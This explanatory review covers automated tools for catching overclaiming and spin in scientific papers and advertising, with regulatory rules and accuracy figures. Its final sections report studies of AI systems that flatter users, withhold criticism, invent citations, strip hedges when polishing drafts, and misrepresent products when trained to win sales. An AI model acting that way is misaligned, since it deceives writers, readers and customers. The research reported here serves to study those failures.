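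The vote missed 21% of the true matches, and 24% of the matches it reported were wrong. In a tool for authors, a missed match could falsely flag a main outcome as missing when the authors had only reworded it, and a wrong match could hide a real switch. The models' explanations would not always help an author decide, since only a little over half were valuable and about a tenth contained invented material. But these models had at most 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and far more capable models were available by the time the study appeared in October 2026. A larger model could also process the whole trial report at once, which Ajdovec and colleagues suggest as a next step.

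In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 22 models to detect spin in whole abstracts. They used 30 cancer abstracts with spin and versions of the same 30 without it, all from the experiment in which spin raised researchers' ratings of a treatment by 0.71 points out of 10. The models' average accuracy was 67%, compared with 50% for guessing. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 97%.

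Yun and colleagues also asked the models how likely each treatment was to help patients. On average, the models rated the treatment 3.38 points higher when the abstract contained spin, nearly five times the effect on human experts. Even the models that were good at detecting spin showed a larger effect than the experts. When the researchers prompted the models to look for spin and then rate the treatment, the difference fell to 1.14 points.

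A second test used 150 abstracts from other medical fields, which GPT-4o had rewritten to remove the spin. Average detection accuracy was lower, at 60%, and so was the effect on ratings, at 1.99 points. Looking for spin first reduced this effect less than it had with the cancer abstracts. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current ones. In practice, a tool should have the model check directly for spin, because the model's overall assessment of the study may already reflect that spin.

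### Finding the evidence inside a paper

Most papers outside medicine have no declared main outcome, so software has to work out which results bear on each claim. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) describes a tool with 23 checks. The simplest use ordinary code to find problems such as a citation with no matching reference. Others use a language model to find causal claims that the study design cannot support, abstracts that contradict the body of the paper, and written descriptions that contradict the statistical results they describe. The last check is the most likely to catch the Drug X conclusion.

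Software has to find the evidence for a claim before it can judge how strong that evidence is, and finding it is difficult. Javaji, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Validate Science?*, built a test called CLAIM-BENCH from 100 papers about AI in which doctoral students had marked the claims and the evidence for them. Among six language models, the best F-score was 0.59 for finding claims and 0.47 for finding evidence. GPT-4 Turbo, which had the best evidence score, found 69% of the evidence passages that the students had marked, but only 34% of the passages it returned were ones the students had marked.

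Some of those extra passages may have been reasonable choices. When a second group of people marked 30 of the papers again, their agreement with the first group was 0.66 for claims and only 0.30 for evidence, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models found more of the evidence when asked about one claim at a time, but this took longer, and they sometimes linked claims to distant, barely related passages in the paper.

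Models can also differ sharply in which small details they flag. *AI-Facilitated Analysis of Abstracts and Conclusions* (Markhasin, 2025) used a chemistry paper whose conclusion contained two details that the main text did not support: that the researchers had obtained 90 mL of a special form of water, and that their starting material was "40-fold enriched". Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged each detail in 19 of 20 runs. OpenAI's o3 also flagged the 90 mL in 19 runs, but it never flagged "40-fold". Running the same check repeatedly may therefore not help, because a model can miss the same error every time. These results come from a single paper, so they cannot show which model is better in general.

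### RIGOURATE's overstatement score

*RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to measure overclaiming. Its system scores each claim from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated). The system compares claims only with evidence in the same paper, so a false claim could still get a low score.

They collected 872 papers submitted to the conferences ICLR and NeurIPS, all of them papers whose reviewers had agreed on the same overall score. They then used eight language models to create the data:

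1. The models voted on which sentences in each abstract and introduction were the authors' own claims. This produced 10,641 claims.
2. They selected passages, tables and figures from the rest of the paper that supported each claim.
3. Each model scored how far the claim went beyond that evidence, first using the paper alone and then again with each of its peer reviews.
4. For the claims set aside for testing, James and colleagues averaged all the scores to get one target score per claim.

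Finally, they trained smaller models to find the evidence and predict the scores. The peer reviews were meant to bring in expert criticism, but they raised the scores by only 0.028 on average. The target scores therefore mostly reflect the eight models' assessments of the papers.

After training, the best evidence finder's top 20 passages included 48% of the relevant ones, up from 41%. The missed passages matter less than that figure suggests, because a claim can have dozens of relevant passages and the finder usually ranked at least one near the top. A bigger problem for a case like Drug X is that the instructions are to find evidence that supports the claim. A search for support would find the improvement in night-time pain but could miss the main outcome, which is what makes the claim misleading.

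James and colleagues compared predicted scores with target scores using a concordance coefficient, which reaches 1 only if the two are equal. The best models without special training reached 0.49. A small version of Alibaba's Qwen3 improved from 0.32 to 0.53 after training on text, and to 0.58 when its input also included the figures. Its average error was 0.15, so a claim with a target score of 0.2 might easily get 0.35.

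A small demonstration used several wordings of a claim from a paper about how language models represent sentences, with the same evidence each time. The paper contained measurements and plots but no mathematical proof. A version that began "We formally prove" scored 0.85. One that called the effect "consistent" and added an unsupported benefit scored 0.6, and one that described it as "one of several dynamics" scored 0.1. At least in this example, stronger claims scored higher, as intended.

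There is little evidence that people would agree with the scores. Two PhD-level evaluators rated 30 claims, less than 0.3% of the data, on a scale from 1 to 5. Their ratings agreed with the automatic scores with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.62, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. James and colleagues call this substantial, but a common rule of thumb is that even tentative conclusions need at least 0.67.

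The other results show how well one model can predict the scores of eight others. If all eight tended to mark confident claims as overstated even when the evidence was strong, a model that learned the same bias would still do well on the test. James and colleagues recommend treating a high score as a reason for a person to look more closely, not as a reason to reject a paper. The score suits a tool for authors better than one for screening papers, because an author can compare the flag with the evidence and ignore it if it is wrong.

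### Listing what a study did not test

Before drafting a paper, Nguyen and Bagci's ScientistCrew system compiles a ledger of the claims that the data support and how far each one extends. An agent called the claim auditor then compares every claim in the draft with the ledger. To test the auditor, Nguyen and Bagci rewrote six claims in a finished paper to go beyond the evidence, for example by extending a result on one dataset to two. The auditor found all six in each of three runs. It also raised two false flags in 57 checks of unchanged claims.

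Overclaims that nobody had planted were harder to find. Two people checked five finished papers, two by ScientistCrew and three by a single AI agent. They found only one error in 618 numbers, but five sentences claimed more than the studies had tested. One abstract began "Label noise lowers the accuracy of linear classifiers", although the study had tested only one, logistic regression. While that paper was being written, the auditor had approved a similar sentence because the ledger contained a valid claim about logistic regression. When Nguyen and Bagci ran the same auditor without the ledger, it flagged the sentence.

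They therefore added a list of things each study had not tested. For Drug X, the list might include "other painkillers", because the researchers compared the drug only with a placebo. Ordinary code then rejects any sentence that uses a listed phrase, unless the sentence cites other work, presents the phrase as a limitation or also states what the study did test. The auditor must also examine every sentence with a universal word such as "all".

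The table shows how three versions did on the five papers. The precision figures follow from Nguyen and Bagci's counts.

| Version | Overreaching sentences caught (of 5) | Acceptable sentences flagged (of 173) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original auditor | 3 | 24 | 11% |
| Auditor with the list | 4 | 21 | 16% |
| List and ordinary code only | 2 | 12 | 14% |

The list helped catch one more sentence, which is weak evidence of an improvement. Nguyen and Bagci also wrote the new rules after seeing which sentences the auditor had missed, so the rules may do less well on other papers. The list can't help with a broad term that nobody thought to include. Its main advantage is that it can produce a specific flag, such as "you tested only logistic regression", which an author can check quickly.

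### Why most flags can be wrong

The auditor with the list caught 80% of the overreaching sentences and left 88% of the acceptable ones alone, yet 21 of its 25 flags were wrong. This is because the base rate of overreach was low. Only 5 of the 178 sentences overreached, so the 12% of acceptable sentences it wrongly flagged far outnumbered the 4 it correctly flagged.

Nguyen and Bagci's number check, which compares the numbers in a finished paper with the study's results, is a more extreme case. On the papers that people had checked by hand, its first version flagged the one real error and 157 of 528 correct numbers, many of them because the program had no value to compare them with. The researchers changed it to send such numbers to a person instead of calling them wrong, and to read tables it had skipped. This reduced the false flags to 47, or 8.9% of the correct numbers. But because there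 was only one real error, only 1 flag in 48 was right, a precision of 2%.

Precision depends on the share of items that are wrong (e), the share of wrong items that the checker flags (r) and the share of correct items that it flags (f):

precision = (e × r) / (e × r + (1 − e) × f)

The next table applies this formula to a paper with 1,000 numbers. It assumes that the checker finds every error and flags 8.9% of the correct numbers. The first assumption is generous, since it is based on a single real error.

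| Wrong numbers | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 89 | 2% |
| 20 | 20 | 87 | 19% |
| 100 | 100 | 80 | 56% |

A tool can look much more precise in a test than it would be in use if flawed claims are more common in the test. In Chen, Yu and Wang's test of evidence ledgers, 61% of all the claims had a problem, as did 81% of the claims the system sent back. If only 50 claims out of 1,000 had a problem, the same system would correctly send back about 44 of them, along with about 311 sound ones, and its precision would fall from 81% to 12%.

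Tests with planted errors can also mislead because planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. ScientistCrew's auditor flagged 3.5% of the sound claims in the test with planted errors, but its later versions flagged 12–14% of the acceptable sentences in the five papers that people had checked. Some of the extra flags may be defensible, since it is often debatable whether a sentence claims too much.

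Low precision matters more when false flags are harder to dismiss. An author can dismiss a false flag about a number by looking at a table. A false flag about an overclaim takes longer to assess, and an author who accepts it without checking may weaken a sentence that the evidence supports.

### What whole-manuscript reviewers find and miss

Some tools check a manuscript for every kind of problem. Google's PAT is one of the strongest, and it found most of the known errors in the test that Jayaram and colleagues ran. Authors submitting to STOC 2026, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, could use it before the deadline. Google Research's *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists* reports that PAT found calculation and logic errors in their papers. A tool that reliably finds such errors may still miss a conclusion that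 exaggerates a correct result.

A simpler AI reviewer can miss most errors of any kind. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two open-weight models, Pixtral-Large and Qwen2.5-VL, on manuscripts with 145 verified errors. The models found 12% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22% when instructed to verify the manuscript's content. As with spin, they found more when the prompt specified what to look for.

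Results also varied widely by type of error. With the ordinary request, Pixtral-Large found about 70% of the invalid statistical claims and p-value errors. Neither model found any of the errors that reversed a trend, which could turn a fall in pain into a rise. Both models are much weaker than the best ones available in late 2026, so the low totals are a poor guide to current tools. But a developer can't assume that a tool that is good at detecting statistical errors will also detect a reversed trend.

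In Stanford HAI's *AI's Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer*, the researcher James Zou says AI is best at finding "objective, checkable inconsistencies" and weaker at judging the novelty or significance of research. Detecting an overclaim can require either skill. A reviewer can check "Drug X is effective" against a p-value of 0.21, but can't determine from the paper's numbers alone whether the trial is a breakthrough, as its abstract might claim.

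Figures remain a weak point even for systems with many separate checks. The two models in the 2026 test found fewer errors when they received a manuscript's figures along with its text. ScientistCrew checks how figures look on the page but does not compare them with the text that describes them. In one of its earlier runs, an AI reviewer found a mismatch between a figure and its description that the citation and claim auditors had both missed.

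## Can advertising copy be checked in the same way?

A checker can look for strong wording in an advertisement as it does in an abstract, but it can seldom compare the claim with the evidence. The Drug X paper contains the result that undermines its conclusion, whereas a face cream poster has room only for a slogan and perhaps a line of small print, and any study behind it is in the company's files. Regulators also judge an advertisement by the impression it leaves on consumers, which a checker cannot always determine from the wording alone.

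### Implied claims, puffery and substantiation

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the national law against deceptive advertising. Its *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983) defines an advertisement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, on a point likely to affect what they buy. The FTC does not have to show that anyone was misled. In the UK, the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) also judges advertisements by their likely effect on consumers, regardless of what the marketer intended.

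An advertisement can state a claim outright (an express claim) or lead consumers to infer it from the wording, pictures, layout or omissions (an implied claim). The FTC considers the whole advertisement, so accurate small print may not make up for a false headline. If reasonable consumers could take two meanings from an advertisement and one is false, the advertiser is liable for the false one. The FTC can often identify an implied claim by reading the advertisement, but sometimes it needs outside evidence, such as a survey, of what consumers understood. It would judge an advertisement for a cure aimed at terminally ill people by how it affects an ordinary member of that group, so a checker would need to know who will see the copy.

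Puffery is exaggeration so obvious that ordinary consumers do not take it seriously. Both regulators generally allow it, but the same word can be puffery in one advertisement and a claim in another. The FTC refused to treat "electronic miracle" as puffery in an advertisement for a television antenna, because the surrounding claims were so exaggerated that the phrase made them more believable. A tool that relied on a fixed list of harmless superlatives would have missed this.

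Substantiation is the evidence an advertiser holds for a claim. The FTC (1984) requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for every objective claim before publishing it, and an advertiser that writes "tests prove" must have the tests. The UK code has a similar rule. An advertiser can therefore break the law with a claim that turns out to be true, although the FTC often considers it inappropriate to prosecute in such cases. The FTC's reason for the rule is that an objective claim also implies that the advertiser has grounds for making it. If the advertiser has none, the claim misleads consumers about the evidence, even if it is true.

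### What a checker needs to know about a face cream

Suppose a company drafts an advertisement for a cream that is "clinically proven to cut wrinkles by up to 50%". Its files contain one study, in which 30 women used the cream for four weeks with no comparison group. Their wrinkles became 12% shallower on average, and 50% shallower in one woman. (The advertisement and the study are both invented.)

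| Question | Where the answer is |
|---|---|
| Is this an objective claim or puffery? | The wording |
| What kind of evidence does "clinically proven" promise? | The wording |
| Did the company test this cream, and against what? | The advertiser's files |
| Is 50% a typical result or the best one? | The advertiser's files |
| How large an improvement do readers expect for themselves? | A consumer survey |

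A language model could answer the first two questions fairly well. A percentage and a reference to clinical proof make the claim objective. A model with access to the regulator's guidance could also flag the verb. According to the ASA's *Beauty and Cosmetics* guidance, a claim that a cream can "reduce the appearance of" wrinkles is likely to be acceptable, but a claim of an anti-wrinkle effect is not. The tool could suggest the milder wording without seeing any study.

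Two recent rulings show how much a model would miss without the files. Beauty Pie advertised a light-emitting face mask as "clinically proven to reduce wrinkles in 4 weeks", with small print citing a study of 28 people. The ASA found that the participants had also used exfoliating pads and a hydrogel mask, neither of which came with the product, so the study could not show what had reduced their wrinkles. A model reading the poster might have questioned the small sample, but it could not have known about the other products.

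The other ruling concerned a poster that called a Eucerin serum "clinically proven" beside the headline "Look up to 5 years younger". The ASA found that the main study had no control group and relied on its 160 volunteers' own estimates of how much younger they looked. In another of the company's studies, participants reported looking five years younger on average, but an objective measure of skin age fell by one year. A checker with access to that study could have flagged the mismatch before the poster went up.

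Similar cases are common enough that law firms publish advice on them. CMS's *Red-faced at the regulator* describes a ruling against Garnier, which had advertised a serum as "clinically proven to reduce hyperpigmentation in 2 weeks". Osborne Clarke tells advertisers to obtain a randomised, placebo-controlled study before using the phrase "clinically proven". If a tool has no access to the files, its most useful flag on the cream advertisement is probably the question "Do you have a controlled trial of this cream, and was 50% the average result?"

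Regulators often judge for themselves how consumers will understand a claim. In both rulings, the ASA stated the likely interpretation without citing a survey. A language model can make the same kind of prediction, but someone would have to test its predictions against real readers' answers.

### How "up to" can mislead

Software that scores certainty might rate "up to 50%" as a weaker claim than "50%", because "up to" looks like a hedge. Hastak and Murphy's study for the FTC, *Effects of a Bristol Windows Advertisement with an "Up To" Savings Claim* (2012), tested whether readers notice the difference. Interviewers in five US shopping centres showed each homeowner one of three versions of an advertisement for replacement windows, chosen at random. The first promised savings of "up to 47%" on heating and cooling bills, the second left out "up to", and the third kept it but added a boxed sentence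 stating that the average owner saves about 25%. The results cover the 344 people who could identify the product and brand.

| Response | "Up to 47%" | "47%" | "Up to 47%" with the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled a saving of 47%, without "up to" | 45.6% | 58.3% | 36.5% |
| Took the advertisement to mean that at least half of users save about 47% | 48.2% | 40.9% | 46.1% |
| Average saving they personally expected | 37.1% | 38.2% | 36.2% |

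In the first row, the difference between "up to 47%" and "47%" narrowly missed statistical significance. With about 115 people in each group, the true difference could be anywhere from zero to about 26 percentage points, so the words "up to" may affect what people recall. They had no clear effect on people's estimates of how many users would save that much, or on the saving people expected.

The boxed average did not help much either. It cut the share of people who personally believed that all or almost all users would save about 47% from 26% to 13%, but it barely changed the average saving people expected. Only 30 of the 115 people who saw the box could recall its figure, and 43% of those 30 still took the advertisement to mean that at least half of users would save about 47%.

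The FTC drew a general conclusion from this one advertisement for one product. In its announcement of the study, it said that advertisers who use "up to" should be able to show that consumers are likely to achieve the maximum under normal circumstances. It had already imposed a stricter test in settlements with five window companies, which had to show that "all or almost all" customers would achieve the maximum. Arnold & Porter's *What Is the FTC Up To* (2012) explains that the FTC limited that test to those settlements.

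The cream would fail both tests, since only one woman in 30 reached 50%. A checker that rewarded hedging might approve "may cut wrinkles by up to 50%", which keeps the misleading number. It would be better to suggest the average of 12%, once a controlled trial has shown that the cream caused the reduction.

### Research on deceptive and greenwashed copy

Software that judges advertising by its wording has trouble telling persuasion from deception. *Language of Persuasion and Misrepresentation in Business Communication* (2025) tested several models that sorted business texts into factual, persuasive and misleading. The models rarely confused factual texts with misleading ones, and most of their errors were between persuasive and misleading texts. This is a serious weakness in a tool for advertisers, because nearly all advertising is meant to persuade.

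Much of the more specialised research concerns greenwashing, which means making a product or company seem better for the environment than it is. The survey *Detecting Greenwashing* (2025) describes models that detect whether a passage makes an environmental claim. Models in two studies scored above 84%, but such models showed signs of depending heavily on particular words. Even a model with a perfect score would only identify the claims that need checking, because an honest environmental claim and a false one can use the same words.

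*EmeraldMind* (2025) checks claims against companies' published reports on their environmental and social performance. Its developers found only one relevant public dataset, GreenClaims, with 91 claims, and could match just 51 of them to a report. Real examples are scarce partly because researchers take a legal risk when they call a named company's claim deceptive. The developers therefore had a language model write both truthful and greenwashing claims based on details from news articles, creating a second dataset, EmeraldData, with 620 examples. Claims that a model invents for a test may be easier to catch than those that a company's lawyers have approved.

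*CHASM* (2026) tests whether models can detect covert advertisements posing as ordinary posts. Its dataset contains 4,992 posts from the Chinese social network Rednote, including many genuine product reviews that look like advertisements. None of the models tested detected the advertisements reliably enough, even with examples in the prompt, though extra training on the dataset improved the open models. Detecting covert advertisements differs from detecting overclaiming, since a covert advertisement can consist entirely of true statements. It is also of little use in a tool for checking one's own writing, because the author already knows that the post is an advertisement.

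### The EU's new rules on environmental claims

Since 27 September 2026, EU countries have had to apply Directive 2024/825, which adds several environmental claims to the list of banned commercial practices. Companies may no longer:

- use generic terms such as "eco-friendly" unless they can demonstrate recognised excellent environmental performance;
- describe a product as carbon neutral because they have paid to offset its emissions;
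- make a claim about a whole product when it is true of only one part;
- display a sustainability label that neither a public authority nor a certification scheme stands behind.

A promise about future performance, such as "climate neutral by 2040", now needs a detailed public plan that an independent expert regularly checks.

These rules make part of the checking easier. A tool can search a draft for terms like "eco-friendly" or "carbon neutral" and prompt the writer to justify them, without predicting what consumers will infer. A more specific statement, such as "all the energy used to make this packaging is renewable", avoids the ban on generic terms, but the company still needs evidence for it. A tool that only steered writers away from the banned words could therefore lead them to replace vague claims with specific false ones.

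### Regulators' monitoring of published advertisements

The largest deployed system with good figures belongs to the ASA. It checks advertisements after publication, so it is not an author-side tool. According to the ASA's *Briefing note on our Active Ad Monitoring system*, the system collects advertisements from social media, search results and websites, AI models flag those likely to break a rule, and experts review the flagged advertisements. It scanned 28 million advertisements in 2024 and, according to the ASA and CAP's *Annual Report 2025*, nearly 60 million in 2025. Advertisers changed or withdrew 22,383 advertisements in 2025 as a result of the ASA's work, but that total includes cases that began with public complaints.

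The best accuracy figures come from a trial on alcohol advertising. The ASA's *Pulse Report* (2025) describes how a language model assessed the text and images of nearly 6,000 advertisements, using the alcohol rules, examples of past rulings and the principles the ASA's experts apply. The model gave a reason for each flag. For example, it flagged the phrase "Gentle on the Waistline" as an unauthorised health claim, and the experts agreed.

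The experts saw a possible breach in about 40% of the advertisements the model flagged. The ASA estimated from a sample of unflagged advertisements that the model caught about 65% of those with a possible breach. If about 4% of all advertisements had a possible breach, as the ASA's overall estimate suggests, the model wrongly flagged only about 4% of the acceptable ones. Most of its flags were still wrong because breaches were rare, as with the scientific checkers.

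The ASA considers 40% worthwhile, since its experts would otherwise have to find the problems among thousands of acceptable advertisements. A copywriter who had to answer three false flags for every two useful ones might be less satisfied. The figures may also differ for misleading claims. Many of the alcohol rules are about irresponsible drinking or appeal to children, whereas about 70% of complaints to the ASA fall under its rules on misleading advertising, according to its *Misleading advertising* guidance. The model did best on clear-cut rules and less well on those that require subjective judgement.

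Monitoring can also show whether an industry follows a ruling. After the ASA ruled against airlines' "sustainable" and "eco-friendly" claims in 2023, it checked about 140,000 advertisements and found five clear breaches. The briefing note gives no comparable count from before the rulings, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

### Checks before publication

Platforms can stop an advertisement before anyone sees it. PPC Land's *Google's 2025 Ads Safety Report* reports that by the end of 2025 Google was reviewing most new responsive search ads, a common text format, at the moment of submission. According to Digital Today, Google also says it blocked more than 99% of policy-violating advertisements before they ran, though that percentage can only include violations Google eventually detected. Google is acting as a gatekeeper that enforces its own policies, and passing its review does not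 mean an advertiser has evidence for its claims.

Advertisers can get advice on a draft from human advisers at Copy Advice, a service run by the Committees of Advertising Practice, which write the UK advertising codes. It answered 4,343 individual queries in 2025. Its advisers can ask what evidence the advertiser holds, which a tool given only the draft can't assess. But they handle very few advertisements compared with the 60 million that the ASA's software scanned.

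Drug companies have a more formal process. Before promotional material is released, medical, legal and regulatory staff typically compare each claim with the drug's approved labelling and the cited studies. In the United States, companies must also send prescription drug promotions to the FDA when they first use them, though the agency does not usually have to approve them beforehand. Language models are more promising for checking drug promotion than most other advertising because the evidence is already on file and linked to the claims. A model could make the first comparison and leave reviewers to decide what impression the advertisement would give.

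### Models trained to win customers

Advertisers increasingly use language models to write copy, and training those models to sell may make them less accurate. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested this with two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Each model wrote competing sales pitches for electronics, based on real Amazon product descriptions. Another language model played 20 customers with different biographies and chose the pitch each preferred. The researchers then trained the two selling models on the winning pitches. In a second version of the training, the models also learned to predict the customers' comments.

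GPT-4o compared each pitch with the product description and flagged misrepresentations. For example, a trained model advertised a watch case as made of soft silicone, a material the description did not mention. The sales gain in the table is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version, minus 50 percentage points.

| Model and training | Sales gain | Misrepresentation before | Misrepresentation after |
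|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, winning pitches | 0.1 | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, with comments | 0.5 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, winning pitches | 6.3 | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, with comments | 5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% |

The paper's abstract reports a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing alongside a 6.3% rise in sales, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 14.0% is the relative increase from 2.28% to 2.60% in the last row, or about three more misleading pitches per 1,000. When El and Zou ran the GPT-4o check three times on the untrained Llama's pitches, the results ranged from 1.76% to 2.54%, so a change of that size could be noise.

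The direction of the effect is better supported. Misrepresentation rose in all four cases, and did so again when the researchers described the customers only by demographic details such as age and income. The largest increase in the demographic version was from 2.44% to 3.58%. GPT-4o agreed with human judges on 18 of 20 sales pitches, but 20 pitches were too few to show how many of GPT-4o's rare flags were false.

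Sales to simulated customers improved, and people also preferred the pitches Llama wrote after training with comments, choosing them over its earlier pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). Misrepresentation increased in too few pitches to explain most of that gain. A seller who used a similar check to remove invented details would probably keep most of the extra sales, although the check might miss vaguer exaggerations, such as "high-quality materials".

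## Do general AI assistants flag misleading drafts or make them worse?

Few writers use a dedicated checker, but hundreds of millions of people ask general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude for help with their writing (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*). Suppose the Drug X researchers ask an assistant to polish their abstract. The assistant might warn them that the main outcome showed no significant effect, or it might praise the abstract and change "effective" to "highly effective". The response depends on how readily the model agrees with its users, what its developer trained it to do, and how the researchers word their request.

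### Kinder feedback for the author

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues asked five assistants to comment on arguments, poems and solutions to maths problems. Some requests added that the user liked the text, disliked it, had written it or had not written it. The assistants gave more positive feedback on the same text when the user claimed to like it or to have written it.

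Those assistants are now obsolete, but later models show a similar pattern. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compares how models judge a stranger's conduct with how they respond when users describe the same conduct as their own. The models sometimes softened their criticism for the user, but more often they withheld it and gave a noncommittal answer. If an assistant did the same with a draft, the writer could easily mistake the noncommittal answer for approval.

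*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reports that models agreed with wrong opinions much more often when the prompt began with "I believe" than with "They believe", while the user's claimed expertise made little difference. A writer might therefore get more candid feedback by presenting a draft as someone else's, although the experiment tested opinions, not drafts.

Current models differ widely in how much they defer to a user's view. *Pander Score* (2026) measures how far a model's stated confidence in a claim shifts toward the view that the user's prompt implies. Among the leading models, scores in ordinary conversation ranged from about zero for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to +28 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. But all 18 models tested went along with doubtful claims far more when the prompt gave an instruction. "Polish this abstract" is an instruction, so a model that challenges doubtful claims in conversation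 may still go along with them when editing a draft.

Writers can ask for tougher comments. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), prompts discouraging sycophancy lowered a score for how positive models' feedback was by roughly 30% to 50%. But a model told to be less agreeable may also find fault with sound work.

Developers have a commercial reason to keep some of the flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), participants talked to an AI about personal conflicts. They rated sycophantic responses as higher in quality and were more willing to use that model again, even though those responses left them less willing to repair the relationship.

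### What developers ask of their assistants

Anthropic and OpenAI both discourage flattery in their published rules for how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, calls for honest opinions even when they are unwelcome. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec call for the assistant to act as a firm sounding board and not to hand out praise. If the Drug X researchers asked whether their conclusion was sound, an assistant that simply said yes would break both sets of rules.

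A request to polish the abstract is different, because the assistant is not making the claim itself. The constitution's honesty rules apply to Claude's own sincere statements, so a persuasive essay written at a user's request does not count as a lie by Claude, even if Claude disagrees with it. Whether Claude should help with a deceptive text depends on the harm the text could do. A fabricated trial result could injure patients, for example, while a one-sided speech for a school debate is harmless. The constitution's standards for a good professional also include not deceiving third parties on a client's behalf.

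The Model Spec similarly allows general persuasive writing on political subjects but forbids content tailored to manipulate the views of a particular person or group.

Neither document requires an assistant to check every draft for misleading claims. The closest rule in the constitution is that Claude should share relevant information by default, though other considerations can outweigh this. The constitution also says Claude should point out when a plan seems mistaken, then respect the user's decision. A Claude model that followed this guidance would probably mention the Drug X problem once, then polish the abstract if the researchers insisted and the likely harm was small.

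In *Paper Pilot*, Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni (2026) tested whether two OpenAI models would point out missing evidence in practice. They gave each model four real papers and asked for a literature review on six topics, with at least one citation for each, but the papers covered only four of the topics. Across 90 attempts to write about an uncovered topic, neither model pointed out the gap. GPT-4o mini wrote confidently about these topics without citing anything. The newer GPT-5.2 tried to supply citations, but 25% of all the citations it gave were invented or credited to the wrong authors.

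When the models were told to use only the supplied papers and to insert a placeholder wherever evidence was missing, they flagged 88 of the 90 gaps and invented no citations. The researchers then told them that the editor would not accept placeholders. GPT-4o mini gave in on 26 of 36 topics, and GPT-5.2 on 2 of 24. An author who wants an assistant to raise problems should ask for this explicitly, and a weaker model may stop raising them when the author objects.

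### How polishing strengthens a claim

Jha and colleagues also wrote three paragraphs whose hedges matched invented data, and asked the models to make the paragraphs "more polished and compelling for a top-tier journal". They counted a revision as drifting if it added an unsupported number, added promotional or comparative words such as "dramatically", or removed hedges. The safeguards were instructions to keep every claim within the evidence. The table gives averages per revision.

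| Model and instructions | Promotional words added | Hedges removed | Revisions that drifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, no safeguards | 1.8 | 3.2 | 30 of 30 |
| GPT-4o mini, safeguards | 0 | 1.0 | 19 of 30 (63%) |
| GPT-5.2, no safeguards | 0.1 | 3.7 | 15 of 15 |
| GPT-5.2, safeguards | 0 | 0.7 | 9 of 15 (60%) |

Without safeguards, the newer model added almost no promotional words but removed at least as many hedges as the older one. An author skimming its version for hype could miss that "may reduce" had become "reduces".

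The test was small, since all 45 revisions without safeguards started from the same three paragraphs. GPT-4o mini dates from 2024, and OpenAI has since released much stronger models than GPT-5.2. The request for "compelling" prose also encouraged stronger wording. A program counted the hedges from a list, so it would have recorded a loss even if the model had expressed the same doubt in other words. The drop in drift with safeguards is more informative than the 100% rate without them, because the same counting method applied to both.

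Summarising can strengthen claims too. Peters and Chin-Yee examined 4,900 summaries by ten models for conclusions broader than the original, such as "the drug is effective" in place of "the drug was effective in these patients" (*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Royal Society Open Science, 2025). The odds of such a generalisation were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by human experts. Asking for accuracy did not solve the problem, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones. Even the newer models are now outdated, but the finding is still relevant to authors who ask an assistant to write an abstract from a finished paper.

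A much larger experiment measured how AI assistance changes readers' impressions of a writer. Röttger and colleagues asked 1,501 people in the UK to write paragraphs giving their opinions on political proposals. An assistant (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o) then wrote another version from the writer's paragraph, notes or numerical rating, which the writer could edit. About 10,000 readers rated the paragraphs without knowing who or what had written them.

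With AI help, writers seemed 7.8 points more confident on a 100-point scale and 4.5 points more extreme. Confidence rose 18.3 points for writers whose own paragraphs had seemed especially unsure, but only 2.6 for those who had already seemed confident. A confident opinion isn't necessarily an overclaim, so this is indirect evidence that assistants make drafts more misleading. But readers use a writer's hesitation to judge how much weight to give a claim, and the assistants removed much of that hesitation.

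The assistant's text was more faithful when writers supplied a full paragraph than when they supplied only a rating. Across 20 scales, readers' impressions changed by an average of 10.5 points when the assistant worked from a rating, 6.0 when it "improved" a full paragraph and 4.8 when it "rewrote" one.

### When an edit changes the meaning

Assistants may sometimes make writing more neutral instead of making its claims stronger. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness and gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini. Those who relied heavily on the model were 69% more likely than people without it to write an essay that took no side. But participants chose how much to use the model, so those with weaker opinions may just have relied on it more.

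The same study also tested editing on 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars. The models received an expert's comments on each essay, and some requests were only for grammar corrections. One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready" for the cars because their advantages did not outweigh their drawbacks. A Claude Haiku model deleted "perhaps" and reversed the comparison, so that the drawbacks no longer outweighed the benefits. It kept the conclusion that the country was not ready, even though the stated reason no longer supported it.

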